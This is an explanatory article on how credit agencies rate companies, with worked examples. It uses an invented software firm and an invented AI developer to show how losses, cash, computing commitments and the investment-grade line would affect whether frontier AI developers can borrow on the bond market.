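# Credit ratings and whether AI companies can borrow on the bond market

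## What a credit rating says and how companies borrow

A credit rating is an opinion, expressed in a few letters, about how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time. S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch Ratings issue most of the ratings that investors use. They grade governments, banks and ordinary companies on much the same scale. Borrowers rated BBB- or higher are investment-grade. Those rated lower are speculative-grade, and their bonds are also called high-yield or junk bonds. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the few other companies that train the most capable general AI models (frontier AI developers) have promised very large payments for chips and computing. Selling bonds is one way to raise the money, and whether an agency rates a company investment-grade or speculative-grade strongly affects who can buy its bonds and how much interest it must offer.

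### Bonds, loans and private credit

A company that sells a bond borrows from whoever buys it. For example, an invented software company, Northgate, raises $400 million by selling 400,000 five-year bonds at $1,000 each. Northgate fixes the coupon, or yearly interest, at 6% when it sells the bonds. A holder collects $60 a year on each bond and gets the $1,000 back at the end of year five.

Holders can sell to other investors in the meantime, and the price then moves while the coupon stays put. Suppose Northgate loses a big customer and its bonds drop to $920. A new buyer still collects $60 a year and, if Northgate pays, $1,000 at the end, all for an outlay of $920. The yield is the single yearly rate of return that equates the price with those future payments. Here it is 8%:

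920 ≈ 60/1.08 + 60/1.08² + 60/1.08³ + 60/1.08⁴ + 1,060/1.08⁵

Investors usually quote the spread, the extra yield over a government bond of the same length, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If five-year government bonds yield 4% throughout, Northgate's spread has risen from 200 basis points to 400. Northgate still pays the same interest on its old bonds, but to borrow another $400 million it will have to offer about 8%, which adds up to $8 million a year more in interest than last time.

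For a bank loan, the company negotiates with one bank or a small group. The interest rate usually floats with short-term market rates, and the lender often writes in covenants, such as a ceiling on total debt, that let it step in early if things go badly. One common form is the revolving credit line, which a company can draw, repay and draw again up to a limit. Banks sell parts of many large loans to others, and loans to companies that already have a lot of debt are called leveraged loans. In private credit, investment funds and insurers lend directly to the company and usually keep the loan. They can agree terms that suit an unusual borrower and often don't require a public rating, but they tend to charge more. A borrower in trouble can renegotiate much more easily with a bank or private lender than with hundreds of scattered bondholders.

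None of these forms of borrowing is safe in itself. Fitch Ratings' *US Corporate Default Landscape Reshaped by Surprise Bankruptcy and Private Debt* (2025) put US default rates over the twelve months to September 2025 at 5.0% for leveraged loans and 3.1% for high-yield bonds. The most notable failure that month was First Brands, a car-parts maker, which surprised the market with the size of its loans and the problems in its off-balance-sheet financing.

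### One company's accounts

Northgate also has a $200 million bank loan, at 6% like the bonds, so it owes $600 million in all. Its year looks like this:

| Northgate, one year | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 |
| Running costs (staff, computing, rent) | −800 |
| **EBITDA** | **200** |
| Interest on $600 million of debt | −36 |
| Tax | −26 |
| **Cash from operations** | **138** |
| Capital spending (buildings, servers) | −150 |
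| **Free cash flow** | **−12** |

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of past purchases over later years and take no cash out of the company now, so EBITDA is a rough measure of the money available to pay interest. It is very rough because it also leaves out capital spending. Northgate's $200 million of EBITDA covers its interest more than five times over, yet the company ends the year $12 million short after buying new servers. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, accounts for those purchases.

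Leverage is debt divided by EBITDA, so Northgate's is 3. The ratio can worsen without any new borrowing. If a price war halves EBITDA to $100 million, leverage doubles to 6, and if EBITDA falls below zero, the ratio is meaningless.

Liquidity is the total of a company's cash, short-term investments and unused credit lines. Northgate has $90 million in cash and an unused revolving credit line of $150 million, for a total of $240 million. At the present rate of cash burn, that would last twenty years. If Northgate doubles its capital spending to $300 million and nothing else changes, free cash flow drops to −$162 million and the same liquidity lasts about eighteen months.

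Suppose Northgate signs a contract to buy $500 million of computing over the next five years. Most promised payments of this kind, called commitments, do not yet count as debt, so Northgate's leverage is still 3. But it owes the supplier $100 million a year whether or not its own customers turn up. If the whole contract counted as debt, its leverage would be 5.5.

### Who gets paid first

Secured debt gives the lender a claim on particular assets, the collateral, which it can seize and sell if the company does not pay. Unsecured debt is backed only by the company's promise to pay. Separately, debt can be senior or junior (subordinated). Junior lenders have agreed to wait until senior lenders have been repaid. Northgate's bank loan and credit line are senior and secured by everything it owns, while its bonds are senior but unsecured.

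Suppose Northgate fails and a buyer pays $450 million for the business. The bank takes its $200 million and the bondholders share the remaining $250 million, a recovery of 62.5 cents on the dollar. But companies often draw on their credit lines before they fail. If Northgate has drawn and spent its full $150 million line, the bank takes $350 million and the bondholders recover 25 cents on the dollar. Any junior lenders would get nothing in either case.

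Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, describes the late-2018 default of AxsessToday, an unrated company. Holders of its secured bonds got all their capital back, while holders of its unsecured bond got back about 34%.

Agencies therefore give two kinds of rating. An issuer rating covers the company's general ability and willingness to pay its debts. An issue rating covers one debt, and may take into account its collateral, its place in the order of repayment and any guarantee from a stronger company. Because junior debt is repaid after senior debt, S&P Global Ratings (2025) typically rates it lower. Northgate might have an issuer rating of BB, a secured loan rated BB+ and, if it sold any, junior bonds rated B+.

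### The agencies and their scales

Moody's says its founder, John Moody, devised the first bond ratings more than a century ago. Today the borrower usually pays for the rating. A company about to sell bonds hires one or more agencies and shares its accounts and forecasts with their analysts, and each agency makes its rating public. Critics have long suspected that being paid by borrowers makes agencies lenient. An agency may also publish an unsolicited rating, which the borrower neither requested nor paid for, and S&P Global Ratings has separate policies for assigning and withdrawing these. S&P Global Ratings says it performs no audit, even for a paid rating, and accepts no duty to independently verify the information it receives.

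The scales line up as follows.

| | S&P | Fitch | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | AAA | AAA | Aaa |
| | AA+, AA, AA- | AA+, AA, AA- | Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 |
| | A+, A, A- | A+, A, A- | A1, A2, A3 |
| | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 |
| **The investment-grade line** | **———** | **———** | **———** |
| Speculative grade | BB+, BB, BB- | BB+, BB, BB- | Ba1, Ba2, Ba3 |
| | B+, B, B- | B+, B, B- | B1, B2, B3 |
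| | CCC+, CCC, CCC- | CCC+, CCC, CCC- | Caa1, Caa2, Caa3 |
| | CC, C | CC, C | Ca |
| In default | SD, D | RD, D | C |

One step on the rating scale, such as from BBB- to BB+, is called a notch. KBRA, a smaller agency, also counts anything below BBB- as speculative. A borrower or debt that agencies grade differently has a split rating.

The definitions of the grades are less precise than the fine steps between them suggest. At S&P Global Ratings, a BBB company has "adequate" capacity to pay, which a bad economy could weaken. A BB company faces major continuing uncertainties. A B company can pay at present, but bad conditions would probably impair its ability or willingness to pay. A CCC company can meet its commitments only if conditions are favourable, and S&P regards default by a CC company as virtually certain. Moody's grades reflect both the likelihood of default and the loss lenders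 would suffer, so a Moody's grade and an S&P issuer rating in the same row of the table do not measure quite the same thing.

Agencies also indicate how a rating may change. An S&P outlook (positive, negative, stable or developing) covers up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and generally up to one year for speculative-grade ones. When a merger or some other sudden event puts a rating in doubt, S&P places it on CreditWatch and normally finishes its analysis within 90 days. An agency can skip both steps and downgrade a company overnight from a stable outlook.

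### How often rated companies default

Every year S&P counts how many of the companies it rated have failed to pay. It groups them by their grade on 1 January and follows each group forward, so a company that began at BBB and slid to CCC before failing still counts against BBB. Serino and Kraemer (2025), in *Default, Transition, and Recovery*, give these averages for 1981 to 2024:

| Grade at the start | Defaulted within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
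|---|---|---|---|
| BBB | 0.14% | 1.36% | 2.86% |
| BB | 0.56% | 5.75% | 10.44% |
| B | 2.93% | 15.60% | 22.02% |
| CCC and below | 26.12% | 46.53% | 50.43% |
| All investment grade | 0.08% | 0.77% | 1.69% |
| All speculative grade | 3.54% | 13.64% | 19.15% |

The next edition, which adds 2025, changes the results little. Global defaults fell by 19% that year, according to S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up*, and Sheridan reports a five-year default rate for BBB- of 2.31%, against 2.40% in the previous edition. KBRA (2026), using a shorter record from 2011 to 2025, also found a much higher default rate below investment grade than above it. The ten-year rate was nearly 18 times as high, compared with about 11 times in S&P's figures.

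Despite those multiples, default risk rises only a little across the investment-grade line. The five-year default rate is 2.40% for BBB- and 2.90% for BB+, one notch lower. It rises faster further down, to 8.28% at BB-, 14.69% at B and 22.03% at B-. Companies also cross the line often. By the yearly averages that Serino and Kraemer report, roughly one BBB- company in eleven drops below it within a year, and about one BB+ company in eight rises above it. If investors treat BBB- and BB+ very differently, part of the reason must be something other than default risk, such as rules that refer to the line.

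Default rates also vary widely around these averages from year to year. Among companies rated B, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 13.84% in 1991. Partly for this reason, S&P says that a rating does not imply any particular probability of default. It does claim to rank safer borrowers above riskier ones, and its record there is good. On a measure where 0 is a useless ranking and 100% is a perfect one, S&P's ratings score 82.9% over one year and 69.2% over seven.

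"Default" covers bankruptcy, missed payments and distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company gets its lenders to swap their debt for something worth materially less than the original promise. Such exchanges made up 59% of the defaults S&P counted in 2024. The company keeps operating after an exchange, but often defaults again. Bloomberg Law's *Distressed-Debt Deals Often End in ‘Hard Default,’ Moody’s Warns* (2026) reports on a Moody's Analytics study of roughly 1,200 borrowers, about a quarter of which later went bankrupt, missed a payment or had a similar "hard" default.

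### What a rating leaves out

S&P Global describes a rating as an opinion about an issuer's ability and willingness to pay, and about the relative likelihood that a debt will default. The rating does not take the bond's price into account. Northgate's bonds could have the same rating at $1,000 and at $920 but be a good purchase only at the lower price. S&P states in its disclaimer that its ratings are not recommendations to buy, hold or sell. A buyer has to work out separately whether the spread covers the expected losses. If B-rated companies default at 2.93% a year and lenders recover, say, 40 cents on the dollar, a large portfolio of their bonds loses about 1.8% a year, so a spread much under 180 basis points would not cover the losses.

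A credit rating doesn't measure what a company's shares are worth. A lender can get back at most the principal and interest, while shareholders keep whatever is left over. A start-up might have a one-in-ten chance of becoming fifty times as valuable and a nine-in-ten chance of ending up worth nothing. Its shares would return five times their price on average, so an investor with many such bets could reasonably want them. Someone who lent it money for a year would be repaid only one time in ten, and would have to charge 900% interest to break even on average.

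## How agencies rate a company that loses money

Agencies rate many companies that lose money, and S&P's corporate criteria set no minimum profit for an investment-grade rating. But much of S&P's method compares a company's debt with the cash its business brings in. An unprofitable company scores badly on those comparisons however promising it is, so its rating depends heavily on how much cash it holds, how easily it can raise more from shareholders and what analysts forecast.

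### S&P's starting grade

Under S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2024), an analyst scores a company's business risk from 1 (excellent) to 6 (vulnerable) and its financial risk from 1 (minimal) to 6 (highly leveraged), then looks up the pair in a table. The table gives the anchor, a starting grade that S&P writes in lower case to distinguish it from the final rating.

Business risk combines industry risk, the risk of the countries where the company operates, and its competitive position. Country risk matters only if it is at least moderately high, so a US company's score depends on the other two. For most software companies, S&P bases competitive position on competitive advantage (45%), scale and diversity (30%) and operating efficiency (25%). It then adjusts the result by up to one category if the level and stability of profits suggest a different result.

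S&P Global Ratings' *Sector-Specific Corporate Methodology* (2025) gives benchmarks for software companies. A strong one typically gets more than 70% of its revenue from subscriptions and other recurring sales, keeps more than 90% of its customers, and spends 3% to 6% of revenue on capital investment. An AI developer with many subscribers could meet the recurring revenue benchmark, but one that builds its own data centres would spend far more than 6% of revenue on capital investment.

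S&P assesses financial risk mainly by leverage and by the ratio of funds from operations (FFO) to debt. FFO is EBITDA minus the interest and tax paid in cash. The first two rows of the table below give the ranges S&P uses for most industries, and the other rows give the anchors.

| | Minimal | Modest | Intermediate | Significant | Aggressive | Highly leveraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debt/EBITDA* | under 1.5 | 1.5–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | over 5 |
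| *FFO/debt* | over 60% | 45–60% | 30–45% | 20–30% | 12–20% | under 12% |
| **Excellent business** | aaa/aa+ | aa | a+/a | a- | bbb | bbb-/bb+ |
| **Strong** | aa/aa- | a+/a | a-/bbb+ | bbb | bb+ | bb |
| **Satisfactory** | a/a- | bbb+ | bbb/bbb- | bbb-/bb+ | bb | b+ |
| **Fair** | bbb/bbb- | bbb- | bb+ | bb | bb- | b |
| **Weak** | bb+ | bb+ | bb | bb- | b+ | b/b- |
| **Vulnerable** | bb- | bb- | bb-/b+ | b+ | b | b- |

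Northgate, the invented software company with $600 million of debt, has $90 million in cash, which S&P would normally subtract from the debt. The remaining $510 million is about 2.6 times EBITDA, which S&P scores as "intermediate". But Northgate's FFO of $138 million is 27% of that debt, which scores as "significant", a weaker result. When the two ratios disagree, S&P uses the one it thinks better indicates future leverage. If the analyst picks the weaker score because Northgate spends slightly more than it earns, and its business risk is "fair", the anchor is bb.

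Some cells in the table hold two grades. S&P Global Ratings (2026) gave Altrad, a French industrial services company, a satisfactory business score, an intermediate financial score and an anchor of bbb-. In *AB Ignitis Group* (2026), S&P gave an energy company in the Baltic states the same two scores but an anchor of bbb. In that part of the table, S&P gives the higher grade to companies near the top of their business category.

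In the last column, only a company with an excellent business could get an investment-grade anchor, and S&P would generally give even that company bb+ if its debt were eight or more times EBITDA and nothing offset it. A company with a weak business cannot get an investment-grade anchor even with no debt. For an investment-grade anchor, a loss-making company with debt therefore has to both improve its business score and get out of the last column. The two are linked, as the treatment of cash below shows.

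### Adjusting the starting grade

S&P may then raise or lower the anchor for several other factors. Conglomerates with at least three separate businesses can gain up to two notches for diversification. Capital structure, which covers matters such as debts that fall due too close together, does not change the anchor for most companies. The other factors matter more to a young company that is spending heavily.

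Financial policy is S&P's view of what managers are likely to do with debt beyond what its forecast already includes. A credible promise to sell shares and reduce debt can raise the rating by a notch. A habit of large and unpredictable investments can lower it by up to three notches at investment grade, but by only one at b+ or below.

Liquidity mostly limits a company's stand-alone grade. If S&P judges liquidity "less than adequate", the grade cannot exceed bb+, and if it is "weak", the grade cannot exceed b-. Plentiful cash adds nothing to an anchor of bb- or higher. It can add one notch to an anchor of b+ or below if S&P expects the cash to last and has no serious complaint about the company's financial policy.

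Management and governance can also lower the rating. S&P Global Ratings' *Management And Governance Credit Factors For Corporate Entities* (2024) lists among its concerns an aggressive controlling owner whom neither an independent board nor independent managers can restrain.

Finally, S&P compares the company as a whole with its peers and can raise or lower the grade by one notch. It expects to do so often, and lists a short operating record among the common reasons. The result is the company's stand-alone credit profile. S&P may then account for help the company would get from a parent or government in a crisis. Ignitis, for example, has a stand-alone profile of bbb and a rating of BBB+.

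### Where Moody's and Fitch differ

Moody's has a separate scorecard for each industry, and the one for software is the nearest fit for most AI developers. It covers scale, business profile, profitability, leverage and interest coverage, and financial policy. Each factor has a fixed weight, and the weighted average produces an indicated grade, which the rating committee can depart from. Negative EBITDA gives the ratios that use it the lowest score, but a high score for scale can partly offset this. In S&P's table, by contrast, the lowest financial score directly restricts the result. At Moody's, a short record and dependence on a few customers mainly lower the business profile score, or lead the committee to choose a grade below the indicated one.

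Fitch also scores a list of business and financial factors, but with no fixed weights. It tends to give more weight to a factor that is much weaker than the others, so an AI developer with excellent growth and very poor cash flow might do worse with Fitch than under a simple average. In most industries, Fitch treats rent as an ordinary operating cost, while S&P and Moody's count lease obligations as debt.

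### When EBITDA is negative

A company with $10 billion of debt and EBITDA of −$3 billion has a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of −3.3, which, read literally, belongs in S&P's best category. S&P's corporate criteria have no explicit rule for this case. But the other core ratio, FFO to debt, is still usable. Negative FFO puts it below 12%, so the company is rated highly leveraged on that measure, regardless of the size of the loss.

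When a company is losing money, the agency's forecast matters more than the latest accounts. For a typical company, S&P Global Ratings averages five years of ratios, giving a combined weight of 25% to the past two years and 75% to the current year and the next two. If S&P expects a company to run short of cash for repaying debt, and its ratios to worsen as a result, it generally drops the past years and weights the current year at 30%, the next at 40% and the one after at 30%. Profits expected in two years therefore help a company's rating somewhat, but profits expected in five years hardly count.

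If a company's revenue is growing by more than 8% a year after inflation, S&P usually looks at FFO rather than free cash flow, so that building for future customers counts less heavily against it. This would help an AI developer that makes money on its current business and spends it all on data centres. It would help one with negative EBITDA much less, because FFO starts from EBITDA.

The definition of EBITDA also matters, and S&P uses its own. S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019), a companion document on ratios and adjustments, does not deduct the cost of paying staff in shares, which makes technology companies look more profitable. But S&P generally deducts development costs in the year they arise, even if the company spreads them over several years, so a developer could not raise its S&P-calculated EBITDA by treating model training as a long-term investment. S&P also usually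 deducts restructuring costs. Companies often publish more generous measures, as WeWork did with its adjusted earnings in 2018.

Cash can help a company's rating by covering losses while they last, which S&P considers under liquidity. S&P also includes expected share sales when it forecasts the cash available for repaying debt, so easy access to equity can improve the forecast before the company raises any money.

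The second way is to subtract the cash from debt. The guidance to S&P's criteria on adjustments (S&P Global Ratings, 2019) says that analysts generally should not do this if business risk is weak or vulnerable, or if a private equity firm owns the company. They can if the company has set the cash aside to repay debt and S&P believes it will do so. The rule makes sense because a struggling company is likely to spend its cash before it repays its lenders. But it makes net debt jump when business risk moves from fair to weak. A company with $10 billion of debt and $50 billion of cash has no net debt if its business risk is fair, and $10 billion if it is weak.

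### A short record and a few large customers

To measure how steady a company's profits are, S&P needs at least seven years of annual figures from much the same line of business. OpenAI launched ChatGPT only in November 2022, and Anthropic and xAI are younger than OpenAI, so none of them has such a record. S&P can instead use the figures of a very similar company. If none exists, the analyst estimates how steady profits are on a scale from 1 (steady) to 6 (volatile).

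A score of 3 means the company's profits are about as steady as its industry's. The analyst can give a 4 or 5 if profits look likely to swing more, for example because new technology could upset that part of the market. A company needs at least five years of evidence to get either the steadiest score, 1, or the most volatile, 6. S&P combines this score with the level of profits, and together they can shift the competitive position by one category at most. A short record also makes it hard to earn the extra notch for financial policy, because S&P looks for five years in which managers kept debt under control or quickly brought it down.

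Customer concentration affects the score for scale and diversity. For software, S&P Global Ratings treats the customer base as concentrated if any one customer provides more than 10% of revenue, or the ten largest provide more than half. These thresholds are guides, and S&P also considers how creditworthy the big customers are and whether the company can keep them. An AI developer that sells a fifth of its output to one very rich technology company runs little risk of an unpaid bill, but the customer might build a competing model or switch to a rival.

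S&P also considers how dependent a company is on its suppliers, including how easily it could replace them. A developer that trains its models on one maker's chips, in one cloud company's data centres, could find switching slow and expensive.

### Which commitments count as debt

An AI developer can promise to pay suppliers several times its annual revenue and still report little debt. S&P adjusts the reported debt, but not for everything the company has promised to pay.

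| Promise | Does S&P count it as debt? |
|---|---|
| Lease on a building or equipment in use | Yes, normally at the value on the balance sheet |
| Lease that is very short compared with how long the company will need the asset | Yes, and S&P may raise the amount |
| Purchase of goods or services not yet delivered | No |
| Take-or-pay contract | Sometimes |
| Service contract that works like a lease | In rare cases |
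| Guarantee of another company's debt | Usually, unless that company is investment-grade |

The main principle is that an obligation generally counts as debt once the company has received what it must pay for. A company that has moved into a data centre has the use of it and owes the rent, much as if it had borrowed to buy the building. If it has ordered computing for next year, the supplier still has to deliver, so Northgate's $500 million computing contract would normally stay out of its debt. For the same reason, a signed lease on a data centre still under construction usually reaches the balance sheet only when the building is ready for use. Adjusted debt can then jump in a year when the company signs no new contracts.

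Computing contracts can be hard to classify as debt or ordinary purchases. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes a minimum amount whether or not it takes the goods, and S&P Global Ratings may treat the obligation as debt. Computing contracts often have such a minimum, but the supplier must also keep the machines running for years, which makes the contract look more like an ordinary purchase. If the supplier sets aside a whole building of chips for one customer for most of the chips' useful life, the arrangement is close to a lease, whatever the contract calls it. Analysts have to use judgment, so two developers with similar obligations could have very different adjusted debt.

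S&P expects the lease debt on a company's balance sheet to be at least three times the next year's payments, and may raise it to that level if it is lower, as it can be when leases are short. For example, a developer that rents chips for $4 billion a year, with one year left on the lease, would report a little under $4 billion of lease debt. S&P could count $12 billion if it thinks the company will have to keep renting. These details come from the 2019 guidance, and S&P has since been moving such material into its main criteria.

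Commitments that S&P leaves out of debt still affect the rating. S&P counts the payments as costs in its forecasts and as uses of cash when it assesses liquidity. It may also take a less favorable view of the company's financial policy if the company keeps signing such contracts without a clear limit.

### Few assets to sell

A railway or power company that fails leaves behind track or power stations that someone else can run. But much of a frontier AI developer's value lies in its models, its researchers and its customers' habits. A rival may soon have a better model, and the researchers can leave. If the company rents its computing power, someone else owns the chips.

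Thin assets do little to an S&P issuer rating, which concerns the likelihood of default. They matter more to the rating of each debt. For speculative-grade companies, S&P estimates what lenders would recover after a default and moves the issue rating up or down from the issuer rating:

| Expected recovery | S&P recovery rating | Issue rating compared with issuer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full, with ample collateral to spare | 1+ | 3 notches higher |
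| 90–100% | 1 | 2 higher |
| 70–90% | 2 | 1 higher |
| 50–70% | 3 | Same |
| 30–50% | 4 | Same |
| 10–30% | 5 | 1 lower |
| 0–10% | 6 | 2 lower |

If Northgate's credit line were undrawn, its bondholders would recover 62.5 cents on the dollar, so with an issuer rating of BB its bonds would also be rated BB. If Northgate had drawn the whole line, bondholders would recover 25 cents and the bonds would be rated BB-. S&P doesn't estimate recovery for investment-grade companies, because they are less likely to default. For those companies, it mainly checks whether a large share of the debt ranks ahead of the bonds.

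Moody's gives a speculative-grade group one overall rating, then moves individual debts above or below it according to the losses it expects on each. Fitch makes detailed recovery estimates for companies rated B+ or lower and mostly applies standard adjustments for higher-rated companies. All three agencies can rate an unsecured bond from a company with few assets lower than the company itself, especially if banks have first claim on those assets.

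If a company owns investments that it could sell to pay down debt without harming its business, such as shares in a listed company, S&P may also add one or two notches to its issuer rating when assessing capital structure. An AI developer's own models don't qualify, because selling them would leave it with little to offer its customers.

### When the rating falls to CCC

The adjustments described above cannot lower a company below b-. To assign a grade in the CCC range, S&P Global Ratings uses a separate test instead of the table. The company must depend on favourable business, financial and economic conditions to meet its commitments, and either its debts must be unsustainable or it must already be vulnerable to missing a payment.

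S&P's ratings within the CCC range differ largely by how soon it expects a default. Broadly, CCC+ is for companies whose debts look unsustainable but that S&P does not expect to default within a year. CCC suggests that default is likely within a year, and CCC- within about six months.

An AI developer that must keep selling shares to cover its losses depends on investors' continued enthusiasm, which is a favourable financial condition. Read strictly, the first part of the test could apply to almost any company with large losses. The second part keeps many such companies at B- or above. If a company has enough cash for several years and little debt falling due, S&P can reasonably conclude that it is not vulnerable now and has time to become profitable.

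### An invented AI developer

The scores in this example are one reading of S&P's criteria. Calder, an invented American AI developer, has revenue of $20 billion, EBITDA of −$3 billion and cash of $50 billion. It has committed to spend $200 billion over ten years on computing that suppliers have not yet delivered, and it has sold $10 billion of unsecured bonds. After $0.6 billion of interest and $6.4 billion of capital spending, it burns $10 billion this year. S&P's analysts expect it to burn $12 billion next year and $8 billion the year after, which would leave $20 billion in cash.

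They score the three parts of its competitive position from 1 (strong) to 5 (weak). Competitive advantage gets a 3, because Calder has an excellent model but several rich rivals. Scale and diversity get a 4, because two customers provide 30% of revenue. Operating efficiency gets a 5. The weighted average is:

0.45 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.80

A score above 3.75 and up to 4.5 means a weak competitive position. Calder's profits are below average, and the analysts estimate their volatility at 5 because the company has no long record. Together, these confirm the weak score. Calder's business risk profile is weak whether S&P considers the industry's risk intermediate or moderately high.

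Because the business is weak, S&P does not subtract the $50 billion of cash from the $10 billion of debt. FFO is −$3.6 billion, or −36% of debt, so S&P classes Calder as highly leveraged. Its ratios are at the bottom of that category, so the anchor is b- rather than b. Strong liquidity raises it one notch, to b. If the remaining adjustments are neutral, Calder's rating is B, five notches below investment grade.

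Now change one input at a time:

| Change | Likely rating |
|---|---|
| None | B |
| EBITDA of −$1 billion instead of −$3 billion | B |
| No customer above 10% of revenue | B |
| Commitments of $50 billion instead of $200 billion | B |
| Half the commitments are leases already in use | B |
| Cash of $10 billion instead of $50 billion | B- or the CCC range |
| Revenue stops growing | B- or the CCC range |
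| EBITDA of +$5 billion | BB+ |

The smaller loss has no effect because FFO is still negative. Spreading revenue over more customers improves the diversity score from 4 to 3 and the weighted average to 3.50, which would make the competitive position "fair". But below-average and volatile profits return it to "weak".

The leases also don't change Calder's rating, because its financial score was already the worst available. Suppose Calder has just moved into data centres that it leases for $10 billion a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 7%, those payments are worth about $70 billion today, so its adjusted debt rises from $10 billion to $80 billion. Cutting the commitments to $50 billion would make Calder considerably safer in the long run but wouldn't raise its rating, because its anchor would stay at b- and it already has the one notch that liquidity can add.

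The amount of cash a company holds affects its grade. If Calder had only $10 billion, it would run out in about a year. S&P would remove the notch for liquidity and would probably judge Calder's liquidity weak, which caps the grade at b-. If Calder also had no firm plan to raise more cash, the CCC test would apply.

Calder would also run short of cash if its growth stopped, though more slowly. If the new computing contracts add $8 billion to yearly costs from next year and revenue stays at $20 billion, Calder burns $18 billion a year instead of $12 billion and $8 billion, and has $4 billion left after three years. The commitments hurt its rating here by worsening the cash forecast rather than the debt ratios.

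Positive EBITDA has by far the largest effect, because it improves several scores at once. If EBITDA is +$5 billion and S&P expects it to last, operating efficiency might improve from 5 to 4 and the level of profits from below average to average. Business risk would then be fair. S&P can also subtract Calder's cash from its debt, which leaves no net debt and lowers financial risk from highly leveraged to minimal. That would give an anchor of bbb-. However, S&P weakens the financial score by two categories for companies with highly volatile cash flow, and if it put Calder in that group, the anchor would be bb+. The comparison with peers could then determine whether Calder is rated investment grade.

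Once Calder is profitable, its rating also starts to depend on how agencies treat its commitments. Including $70 billion of leases on its newly opened data centres, its net debt would be $30 billion, or six times its EBITDA of $5 billion. The anchor would drop from bb+ to b.

The cutoff in S&P's treatment of cash could produce an odd result even without a profit. If Calder had a broader customer base and S&P's analysts estimated the volatility of its profits at 4 instead of 5, its business would count as fair. S&P could then subtract the cash, and a company losing $3 billion a year could get the same bb+ anchor as the profitable version of Calder. A rating committee would probably resist this, for example by taking a harsher view of Calder's financial policy or of how it compares with its peers. But the example shows how much can depend on small judgements about a young company's business.

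Calder's bonds could have a lower rating than Calder. In a US bankruptcy, a company can usually cancel its supply contracts, and the suppliers' claims for damages generally rank alongside unsecured bonds. Suppose Calder fails and a buyer pays $12 billion for its models and customer contracts. The bondholders are owed $10 billion and have no secured lenders ahead of them, so they could be repaid in full if suppliers had no claims. If the suppliers' claims came to $50 billion, the $12 billion would have to cover $60 billion of debts and bondholders would recover 20 cents on the dollar. S&P would then rate the bonds B-, one notch below the company.

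## What changes at the investment-grade line

The profitable version of Calder could be rated BBB- or BB+, depending on how S&P compares it with its peers. The two grades carry almost the same default risk. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, the difference in S&P's five-year default rates costs them only about 6 basis points a year. But the investment-grade line falls between the two grades, and Calder would face largely different buyers on each side, who would expect different terms.

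### Insurers' capital charges

Insurers are among the largest holders of US corporate bonds. State regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), make each insurer hold capital against possible losses on its bonds. NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2024) gives these charges for life insurers' 2025 filings, before tax and before an adjustment for how many different borrowers the insurer lends to:

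| Rating | Capital needed per $100 of bonds | Increase from one notch higher |
|---|---|---|
| BBB+ | $1.26 | $0.25 |
| BBB | $1.52 | $0.26 |
| BBB- | $2.17 | $0.65 |
| **The investment-grade line** | | |
| BB+ | $3.15 | $0.98 |
| BB | $4.54 | $1.39 |
| BB- | $6.02 | $1.48 |
| B+ | $7.39 | $1.37 |
| B | $9.54 | $2.15 |
| B- | $12.43 | $2.89 |

The capital charge for life insurers now rises fairly smoothly across the investment-grade line. It increases by 42% from BBB to BBB-, 45% from BBB- to BB+, and 44% from BB+ to BB. An insurer that wants a 10% yearly return on its capital would need about 10 basis points of extra yield to make up for the increase from BBB- to BB+.

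The jump in insurers' capital charges at the investment-grade line used to be much larger. Until 2021, all three BBB grades had the same charge of about 1.3%, and all three BB grades had the same charge of about 4.5%, so a downgrade from BBB- to BB+ more than tripled the capital an insurer needed. Milliman's *Life RBC C-1 factors* (2021) lists the larger number of bond categories among the main changes that year. A proposal from the American Academy of Actuaries, which J.P. Morgan (2021) reproduced, would have kept more of the jump, with a charge of 1.94% just above the line and 3.65% just below it. Most academic studies of the line use data from before 2021, when insurers had a stronger reason to avoid BB+ bonds than they have today.

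Some insurance rules still depend on the investment-grade line. Many states cap an insurer's speculative-grade holdings, often at 20% of its assets, with lower limits for the weakest grades. Property and casualty insurers can generally carry investment-grade bonds at a value based on what they paid, but must mark speculative-grade bonds down when the market price is lower. If Calder's bonds were downgraded to BB+ and their price fell to 90 cents on the dollar, such an insurer would report the loss at once, even if it planned to hold the bonds until Calder repaid them.

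The NAIC also doubles the capital charge on a life insurer's ten largest exposures, excluding bonds rated A- or higher and some other safe assets. If Calder were among an insurer's ten largest exposures, the insurer would need $4.34 of capital per $100 of Calder's debt at BBB- and $6.30 at BB+. The debt of an AI developer that borrows tens of billions of dollars could therefore be expensive for insurers to hold even if it is investment-grade.

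Federal rules matter less at the investment-grade line than they once did. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations. Banks can still buy only "investment-grade" bonds for many purposes, but they now have to judge the borrower themselves and cannot rely on its rating alone.

### Funds and bond indexes

Private investment rules also use the line. A pension fund gives each manager it hires a mandate, a written set of limits on what the manager can buy. The mandate might allow only investment-grade bonds, or allow up to 10% of the portfolio to be in bonds rated below the line. Some mandates give the manager a few months to sell a bond that falls below the line, while others leave the timing to the manager. In the US, a mutual fund that calls itself an investment-grade bond fund must normally keep at least 80% of its assets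 in such bonds.

Index funds have less choice because they try to match a published list of bonds. The main index providers keep separate lists for investment-grade and high-yield debt. When a company's bonds cross the line, the provider usually moves them to the other list at the end of the month, and funds that track either list closely have to buy or sell them.

When agencies disagree about a bond, known as a split rating, whether it counts as investment grade can depend on the index provider. Bloomberg uses the middle rating if S&P, Moody's and Fitch have all rated the bond, and the lower one if only two have. ICE, which runs a rival family of indexes, uses an average. Suppose two agencies rate Calder's bonds BBB- and the third rates them BB-. The bonds would enter Bloomberg's investment-grade index because the middle rating is BBB-, but they would enter ICE's high-yield index because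 the average is BB+.

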